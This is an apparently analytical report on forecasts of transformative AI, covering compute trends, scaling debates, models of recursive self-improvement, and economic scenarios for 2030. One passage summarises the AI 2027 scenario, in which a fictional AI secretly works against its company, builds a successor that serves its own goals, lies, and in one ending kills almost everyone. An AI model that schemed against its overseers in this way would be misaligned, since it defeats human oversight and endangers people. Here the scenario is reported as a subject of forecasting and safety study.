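Genewein and colleagues divide the past decade's growth in "effective compute" into three factors. Each year, better chips provide about 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year. The researchers round this down to ten, which they describe as a conservative estimate with a wide margin of error.

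The next table shows what would happen if some of these factors stopped growing.

| What stops growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.25× | 11 months |
| Hardware spending | 4.5× | 18 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.75× | 21 months |
| Both | 1.5× | 5.7 years |

#### Money

Spending is the factor most likely to slow first. It grows 2.5-fold a year, so a developer that spends $1 billion on a training run today would have to spend $39 billion in four years. Investors will pay that only if they expect AI to earn it back. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would still grow at about 60% of its present exponential rate. If time horizons depend on effective compute, a doubling time of four months would then lengthen to about six and a half. The slowdown could be greater, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

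#### Power and chips

More hardware also needs more electricity. Suppose a training run uses 100 megawatts, compute grows 3.75-fold a year and chips become 1.5 times as energy-efficient each year. Power use then rises 2.5-fold a year and reaches 3.9 gigawatts after four years, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Doubling the number of chips may also not double the useful work, because chips can spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. The OECD's scenarios draw on an estimate that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. That estimate already allows for some slowing, since it implies growth of about 3.2-fold a year from GPT-4's training in 2022, compared with roughly fourfold a year over the past decade.

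#### Data

Developers could run out of high-quality human text later this decade. They can replace some of it with data that models generate, but repeated training on unfiltered output can make a model worse. Generated data works better when developers can separate good output from bad, for example with a program that checks a proof or a simulator that shows whether a plan succeeded. They can then use compute to produce more training data. Genewein and colleagues therefore think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it. Tasks that require judgement are again the hard case, since nobody has a reliable automatic way to score a research agenda or a business strategy.

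#### If the frontier stalls

Even if the best models stopped improving, today's abilities would become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of compute now would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the resulting mass automation of mental work "Cognitive Industrialization". It could change the economy a great deal, although the tasks that still needed people would limit how much.

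### The case for a new method

Yann LeCun, the former Meta scientist whose ideas shaped V-JEPA 2, doubts language models partly because he expects their errors to accumulate. If a model makes a fatal mistake with probability e at each step, it gets through n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, the model completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time and a 5,000-step task less than 1% of the time.

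The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model can't recover from its errors. Models trained with reinforcement learning have learned to check their work and fix mistakes, so far fewer errors make the task fail. The growth of time horizons is hard to explain otherwise. Errors that a model doesn't notice still accumulate, which may be one reason the 80% horizons are so short.

Recent evidence suggests that the networks themselves are getting better at reasoning, so the gains don't come only from letting models write more before they answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model on problems that it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and roughly estimated its time horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and to reach about 30 minutes only at the end of the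 decade.

#### Learning during use

People get better at a job as they do it, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed after release. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests part of the ability to learn from experience. It puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored less than 1%.

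By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It described the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track them. In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the result a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently the model learned.

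The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. But the same model scored 37 points higher when it had a better way to preserve its work, so at least some of what looks like an inability to learn is a shortage of memory, which developers can fix without a new paradigm. ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a model can build up expertise over months in a job, and present systems have not yet shown that they can.

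#### New concepts

Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier". Language models learn from concepts that people have already formed, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. If a model were trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton, it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that such a model could work out general relativity.

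In 2026, AI systems have produced new mathematics, including a proof, announced by OpenAI, about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that they can go beyond what people have written, but mostly by using concepts that people supplied. Astra's shorthand for the rules of a game is a small example of forming new concepts. Neither result comes close to inventing calculus, but transformative AI may not need to do that. Most economically valuable work and a good deal of research use existing concepts, so a barrier to forming new ones would be a stronger reason to doubt that present methods can reach superintelligence than to doubt that they can reach transformative AI.

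### What would count for or against this path?

The evidence so far favours scaling with refinements over the claim that language models are a dead end. Critics have named several abilities that models lacked, and developers have since improved most of them without replacing the basic method. The case for scaling is still incomplete because progress is clearest on tasks where a computer can check the result.

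The strongest support for this path would be steady improvement on work that can't be scored automatically. METR's test-design task is a good example, since models start from zero. If METR's staff began to find a fair share of AI-designed tests useful within the next few generations of models, without a change of architecture, the main objection would be much weaker. Sarma and colleagues suggest a more practical threshold: governments should rethink their longer timelines if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. To match real conditions, such a test should use existing projects with unclear requirements and report success at 80% or more.

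Scaling up present methods would seem less likely to be enough if developers kept adding compute at the present rate but time horizons on real work stayed at a few hours, or if 80% horizons barely grew while 50% horizons lengthened. A breakthrough from a system with a very different design would also count against scaling, particularly if that system learned continuously and soon overtook much larger language models.

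If a lack of money or electricity slowed the growth of compute, and progress slowed with it, present methods would still work but would take longer to reach transformative AI. More investment could then speed progress up again. But if progress slowed while compute kept growing, more investment of the same kind would not help. Forecasters can tell these cases apart only if they track compute alongside capability. They should also state in advance which changes they would count as a new paradigm. Otherwise, both those who think scaling is enough and those who think it isn't could claim almost any future success as support for their view.

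## Could AI systems speed up AI research itself?

If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, each improvement in AI could bring the next one sooner. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Developers now use language models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, so researchers can begin to measure how strong this feedback is.

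Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate three claims that people often confuse:

- **Automatability:** AI can do AI research at least as well as people, at the same cost.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration:** AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same.
- **Intelligence explosion:** AI capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

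AI could take over all AI research without making progress accelerate, because the difficulty of finding good ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them. Progress could also accelerate for years without its rate ever approaching infinity.

### The scenario in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scenario of this path. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. The team started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

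The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up its own research.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code well under careful management | 1.5× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best research engineers, but has weaker judgement | 3× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Writes code better than any person | 4× |
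| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any person | 50× |

The last column shows OpenBrain's rate of progress relative to what its staff would achieve without AI. It rises much more slowly than the size of the AI workforce. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, because coding is one part of research. Since about half of past progress came from extra compute, overall progress is roughly twice as fast.

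The jump from 4× to 50× depends on what AI researchers call taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. OpenBrain uses its cheap coding labour to build training tasks that teach its models this judgement. This is the weakest step in the scenario, because taste is hard to score automatically, and the models' failure at METR's test-design task gives little reason yet to expect it to work.

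#### The two endings

By September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team has evidence that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Politicians and generals come to depend on Agent-5's advice. By the end of 2028, factories it directs produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese systems then negotiate a peace deal that puts a single AI in charge, and in 2030 that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

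In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It then trains a model whose reasoning people can read, but this model speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The American government merges the leading projects to protect the country's lead. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, power then falls by default to fewer than a hundred technology leaders and government officials.

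The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. They don't recommend either ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that one of them, Thomas Larsen, has since argued for an international agreement to spread the same development over perhaps a decade.

#### The authors' own dates

The title of AI 2027 is misleading about when Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AGI. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were later. The most likely year and the median can differ because AGI could arrive much later than expected but not much earlier. Astral Codex Ten reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested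 reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

### A model of the feedback loop

A short formula shows when the loop speeds up and when it runs down. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.6, doubling R makes A grow about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones used a formula of this kind in 1995 to describe innovation in general.

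If people do all the research, A can keep growing at a steady rate only if companies keep hiring. That has been the usual pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors. If AI does the research, better software makes the researchers themselves more productive. Suppose that R rises in proportion to A. The formula then becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table starts from a common estimate that software efficiency triples every year, so the first doubling takes 7.6 months.

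| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 107% | 8.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 6.3 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 93% | 4.7 years |

With λ = 0.6, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. In the formula, A therefore becomes infinite after about 9.4 years. With λ = 0.4, A also grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last and A never becomes infinite.

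Near the threshold, the loop accelerates progress only slowly. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, but even in the accelerating case they only double the speed of progress. A 50-fold speed-up would take 56 doublings. In *AI 2027*, the speed of progress goes from 1.5 to 50 times normal in about 18 months, so most of that rise must have another cause. While AI is taking over research from people, R can grow much faster than A.

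In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson modelled research and the wider economy as collections of tasks that AI automates one after another. He thought there was about an even chance that it would take less than three years to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 by the group behind *AI 2027*, covers the handover in more detail. It extends METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could do all of a company's coding, then estimates how quickly AI would acquire research taste. It put fully automated coding about three years later than the group's April 2025 forecast, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The group has continued to update its dates since.

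### What would stop the loop?

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail at some point. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow growth long before then, bending the curve into an S shape, but they stress that nobody knows where the friction would begin. A loop that fades after making software ten times as efficient would add as much progress as the industry makes in a good year or two, whereas a millionfold gain could transform society.

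#### Time to train the next model

A better model can help with research only after someone has trained it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" for the time each round of improvement takes, and shows that growth can reach infinity only if this time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes three months, and successive generations double, triple and quadruple software efficiency, and so on, efficiency reaches 2, 6, 24 and then 120 times its starting level in the first year. This growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency is still finite at every date. Ord concludes that infinite growth is harder to reach than economic models have suggested.

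#### Parts that AI can't improve

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help much more with some parts of model development than with others, which could cause short growth spurts. Suppose that training requires two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI makes the first process 100 times as efficient and can't improve the second, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5. Efficiency has nearly doubled, but almost no further gain is possible until someone improves the second process.

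Having little room for improvement has the same effect. If a program already uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. AI may also help most with improvements that take little compute to check, such as a faster program, and least with those that require a large training run, such as a new architecture.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The strongest objection to a rapid take-off is that AI research needs compute as well as ideas. A company could run a million copies of an AI researcher, but most would add little if they all had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

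Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is research labour, E is compute for experiments, and both matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research effort is:

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The next table shows how much R rises if a company multiplies its research labour but keeps the same compute.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
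|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the supply of compute limits how far additional AI labour can raise research effort, but when σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

AI systems that are better researchers could speed up AI research by choosing more informative experiments, finding bugs before a run starts, and testing ideas on small models first. But some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and finding out which ones requires a large run.

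In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ using data on staff and compute at leading AI companies. Their first estimate was about 2.6, which would let AI labour replace most experiments. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero. In a 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they call the findings inconclusive, so the parameter that matters most for the objection remains very uncertain.

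#### Do better algorithms need bigger models?

A shortage of compute could also limit the benefit of existing ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the efficiency of pre-training has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. This could mean that many improvements help only at large scale. If so, a company that automated its research but could not buy more chips would soon develop better algorithms that it lacked the compute to benefit from.

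A less discouraging explanation is that companies have been buying more chips every year, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well on huge models. If compute stopped growing, they would look for different methods, and might find them.

More money could relieve both bottlenecks. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This wider loop is slower, since a company has to build data centres and find electricity for them, and residents may object. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

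### How much does AI help researchers now?

The most rigorous study of AI's effect on skilled software work is out of date. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026. The developers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

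Most of the later evidence comes from surveys and company figures. Technical workers surveyed by METR in May 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff about Claude Mythos Preview, they estimated a roughly fourfold gain, but Cunningham and colleagues consider that estimate very likely too high.

Anthropic also reports that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Writing code is only part of the job, however. If it took half an engineer's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the whole job would take 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56%, of the original time. The engineer would be about 1.8 times as productive, within the range from METR's survey.

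Results on research tasks are mixed. Models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. This is the best sign so far that research taste can improve, although Anthropic was testing its own models.

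As OpenAI's completion rates showed, agents still can't do most longer research tasks alone. Naam's objection about reliability is especially strong here, because a researcher who has to check every result can manage only a few agents, however many the company can afford to run.

Even so, OpenAI evidently finds agents useful. The share of its research compute that went to AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. But that figure measures use rather than benefit, and the share may have started very low.

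If METR is right that the recent acceleration at Anthropic came mostly from AI's help, AI research automation has already sped up progress noticeably. That doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this with the data available in September 2026. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

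- **The return to research**, which is λ/β in the formula above. They estimate it by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** On the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- **The effect of capability on research effort**, which is the hardest to measure.

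Since the return to research is about 1, the loop sustains itself if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. For that to happen, an extra 4.5 points must double research effort, or about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the actual figure with the threshold over the period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start, AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If its help then grew to Anthropic's fourfold estimate, the gain was about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive over the same period. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

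This is a reasonable best guess, but fairly small changes to the inputs would reverse it. The return to research depends on how fast software has improved, and estimates of that vary widely. The table holds the growth of research inputs constant at threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
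| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

A 2026 estimate that includes every stage of training puts the gain at tenfold a year. On that figure, the 9% would already be above the threshold. The timing of AI's help also matters. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 9 points instead of being spread over 16, it would have met the 15% threshold too.

Other corrections, however, make a self-sustaining loop less likely. The fourfold gain is self-reported and applies only to people's work, which is just one input to research. An earlier study found that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training major models. If labour has a similar weight in research effort, making it four times as productive would multiply total effort by about 1.6, or 3% per point. OpenAI's rapidly growing use of AI coders also means that research inputs have recently grown faster than threefold, which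 would lower the return to research. At 3% per point, the loop would be below the threshold even on the tenfold estimate, so it is probably not yet self-sustaining.

### Would faster AI research transform society?

A self-sustaining loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. AI could become superhuman at writing and optimising code while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Software, mathematics and computational chemistry would then advance quickly, while most of the economy changed much more slowly.

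Narrow progress could still become broad if an AI that was only trying to raise benchmark scores discovered a method for learning from very few examples, or for continuing to learn after release. Developers could use that method to teach models jobs that have too little training data today. *AI 2027* assumes something like this, since its AI researchers soon produce systems that excel in politics, strategy and manufacturing. Without such a breakthrough, this path could lead to extraordinary AI research but not to transformative AI.

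Forecasts about this path often concern different events, so they also need to be compared with care. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, a conclusion he calls reluctant. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. Clark made his forecast later, which explains some of the difference. But he was also forecasting automation, which can happen without the acceleration that the METR participants were forecasting.

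AI companies could resolve much of the uncertainty with data they already have or could easily collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest a cheap survey in which research managers estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, and both. In a better but more expensive test, companies would give randomly chosen teams extra AI labour or extra compute and compare their results.

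Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant warning sign of rapid gains, and propose that governments rethink their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of that research. This trigger would be more useful alongside a measure of research speed. Even if AI did half the work instantly, research would only double in speed if people still had to do the other half at their present pace.

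## Could AI transform society without a single human-level system?

AI could also transform society through many limited systems that together do a large share of the world's work, even if no single system matches people at everything. The size of the change depends on how many tasks the systems cover and how quickly people adopt them.

### Comprehensive AI services

The fullest description of this path is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed thinking about advanced AI in terms of the services it provides, rather than as one artificial mind with its own goals. A service in this sense does one specific task, with limits on its results, resources and time (Lee, 2021, *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*). A translation service, one of Drexler's examples, could become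 better than every human translator while doing nothing except translating.

Drexler summarized the argument in a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks. AI can automate tasks, so it will eventually automate the development of AI. Services can then develop further services, until they cover nearly everything people want done. If a hospital needed a system to schedule its operating theatres, for example, development services would collect the data, train a model, test it and deliver it. Although no single service would be general, the whole collection would be, because it could add any ability it lacked.

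Drexler's account also involves a feedback loop in AI research, but many separate tools improve the technology while people decide what to build with it, whereas in *AI 2027* one system takes over the research and designs its own successor. Drexler argued that people could guide and monitor the work from outside the research loop without slowing it down. He did not think this made the path safe, since cheap and powerful services could help criminals or help someone build a dangerous agent.

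#### Are general agents a better product?

The AI products of late 2026 only partly fit Drexler's description. AlphaFold is a bounded service, but most commercial AI comes from a few general language models, which companies sell in several sizes and customers use for work ranging from contracts to software. Developers have mostly pre-trained one broad model and then adapted it to particular jobs, whereas Drexler expected them to build broad abilities by combining narrow ones.

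General models have a cost advantage because a developer trains the model once and spreads the expense over every use. General agents may also be more useful. With separate services, somebody has to divide up the job, choose a service for each part and connect them, whereas a general agent could accept an instruction such as "find out why sales fell and fix it". An investor might pay even more for an agent that looked for profit wherever it could with little supervision. An early response, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), treats Drexler's ideas as important but questions many of his conclusions.

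Drexler replies that a system can know a great deal and still have a narrow job. A translator works better if it knows about law, medicine and cooking, but it doesn't need a wider task. Customers can therefore get the benefits of a general model through a service that takes one request, works within a budget and stops. They can also have competing services check each other's work.

The reply deals well with cost but less well with convenience. Customers want to delegate longer and vaguer jobs, and developers are training agents to do them. An agent that runs a month-long project may have a budget and a deadline, but it makes so many decisions that "bounded" is no longer a very informative description of it.

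### Collectives of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that work together, none of which is generally capable alone. One agent could divide up the work of writing a financial report, a second search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them with code. Safety tests that examine one model at a time could miss what the group can do. The paper therefore proposes controlled markets in which agents trade services under rules, with records that people can audit.

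A collective needs its agents to catch each other's mistakes. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the failures, never rejects good work, and allows one more attempt with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 97.2% of the time, and the whole job succeeds 89% of the time. The improvement would be smaller if the checker ran on the same model as the workers, because it would probably overlook some of the same mistakes they do.

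### AI as normal technology

Even a complete set of services changes little until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications and adopting them. Methods can improve within months. Applications take longer, because a product has to work reliably outside the laboratory. Adoption is slowest, because organisations have to change their procedures, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for errors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

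Hospitals show why caution can be justified. Many American hospitals adopted a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that it missed about two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be normal in their sense and still eventually transform society. They claim that the change would be gradual and that people would stay in control of it.

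#### The example of electricity

The economic historian Paul David studied why electricity took so long to raise productivity in factories. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the flow of work.

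Companies that add a chatbot to an unchanged process may be at a similar stage. Economists describe a "J-curve", in which productivity dips while firms pay for reorganisation and rises only afterwards.

#### How much do firms use AI?

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) draws on surveys by the US Census Bureau. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers. In 23% of firms, workers used generative AI for their own tasks.

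These figures overstate how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for one task a week. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect tasks that made up about 14% of work, and that people used it for about 10% of that work, or about 1.4% of all work. The 14% is probably too low, because it comes from late-2025 data on one company's model and leaves out rare uses.

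#### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

Companies don't have to rebuild factories to adopt software, and AI could help with its own adoption by connecting a model to an old database, cleaning up the records and writing instructions for staff. New companies built around AI could also take customers from slower, older ones. This argument for fast adoption is strongest for office work inside a single company. It is weaker for medicine or aviation, where much of the delay comes from trials, legal liability and regulation, and better software shortens that delay only a little.

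A deeper disagreement is whether people will remain necessary. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) define transformative AI as a suite of algorithms that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. This is stricter than Karnofsky's definition, but it too can apply to many systems together. They model the combination of human work and AI with the same kind of formula that economists use for research labour and compute. As long as cognitive work requires both people and AI, the supply of human work limits what extra AI can add. If AI can replace people entirely, more AI always adds more cognitive work. They regard this as the difference between transformative AI and a normal technology, and expect physical capital, such as computers and robots, to become the main limit on growth once AI can replace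 people.

### From capability to output, wages and jobs

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company with an interest in the subject. Their model calculates what assumptions about AI imply for the American economy up to 2030. The results don't depend on whether one system does the work or thousands do.

The model treats the economy as a large number of tasks. Four quantities describe AI's part in them:

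- **Reach (m):** the share of work that AI can affect.
- **Diffusion (d):** how much of that work people actually do with AI.
- **Gain (a):** the increase in productivity when they use it, as a logarithm.
- **Automation share:** how often AI does the task alone, rather than helping a worker.

The rise in overall productivity is roughly:

0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is labour's share of national income. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. Output rises by more than that because AI also makes it worthwhile to build more equipment and data centres.

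When AI automates a task, the money that paid for the labour goes to the owners of capital. Demand falls for workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62% of all workers. Their wages adjust slowly, so firms also lay people off. Some find work in other occupations, where wages rise because labour has become relatively scarce, but a software engineer needs time to retrain as an electrician. Unemployment grows when people lose cognitive jobs faster than they can move into other occupations.

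| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Assumptions for 2030*** | | | |
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ***Results for 2030*** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
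| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the typical answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario.

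#### What produces growth of 15%?

Rapid diffusion matters most. AI's share of all work rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030, doubling every nine or ten months. In the model, the share rises from 17% to 30% in the final year, which is why growth is so high that year. AI also has to more than double productivity wherever people use it, work alone nine times out of ten, and create no new cognitive tasks for people.

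The scenario then requires an enormous amount of new capital. Productivity accounts for 7.3 percentage points of the 15.4% growth, and nearly all of the rest comes from extra capital. By 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 times annual output, so the addition is worth nearly twice annual output, built in three and a half years on top of ordinary investment. Total American investment is normally about a fifth of GDP. The stated timetable is therefore hard to believe, even if foreign investors pay for part of the new capital. When Korinek and colleagues assumed that capital was harder to add, the increase in GDP fell from 32% to 21%.

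Faster research contributes little. By 2030 it raises the stock of ideas only 0.6% above its normal path, because research still depends on physical work and its benefits take decades to build up. This figure is probably too low, since the model includes feedback from research to better AI only through its assumptions about what AI can do. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, explains that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The services and research paths may therefore combine. Automated research could supply the abilities, while adoption would determine when they affected the economy.

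The model can also describe very capable AI with slow adoption, a combination missing from the British scenarios. Suppose AI is as capable as in the extreme scenario but spreads only as far as in the modest one, so that it does 10% of work rather than 30%. Solving the model's equations for this case gives a GDP about 12% higher than it would be without AI, even if every displaced worker finds a new job immediately. That would be a large gain, but not a new industrial revolution by 2030.

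#### Who would gain?

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that workers' share of income can fall without their total pay falling. In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls from 60% to 45% while GDP rises by about a third. Since 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60, total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI.

A large amount of income shifts between workers, which the total does not show. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that moving about 9% of GDP to cognitive workers would make up their loss and still leave everyone else better off.

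Compensating workers becomes much harder if AI replaces them without being much better than they are. One such case combines the reach, diffusion and gain of the substantial scenario with the automation share of the extreme one. AI also creates no new tasks, and the capital it needs is hard to supply. GDP rises by 7.2%, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would be without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gains.

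According to Anthropic, some outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated effects already visible, and some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all. The model leaves out advanced robots and government responses.

### Gradual loss of human influence

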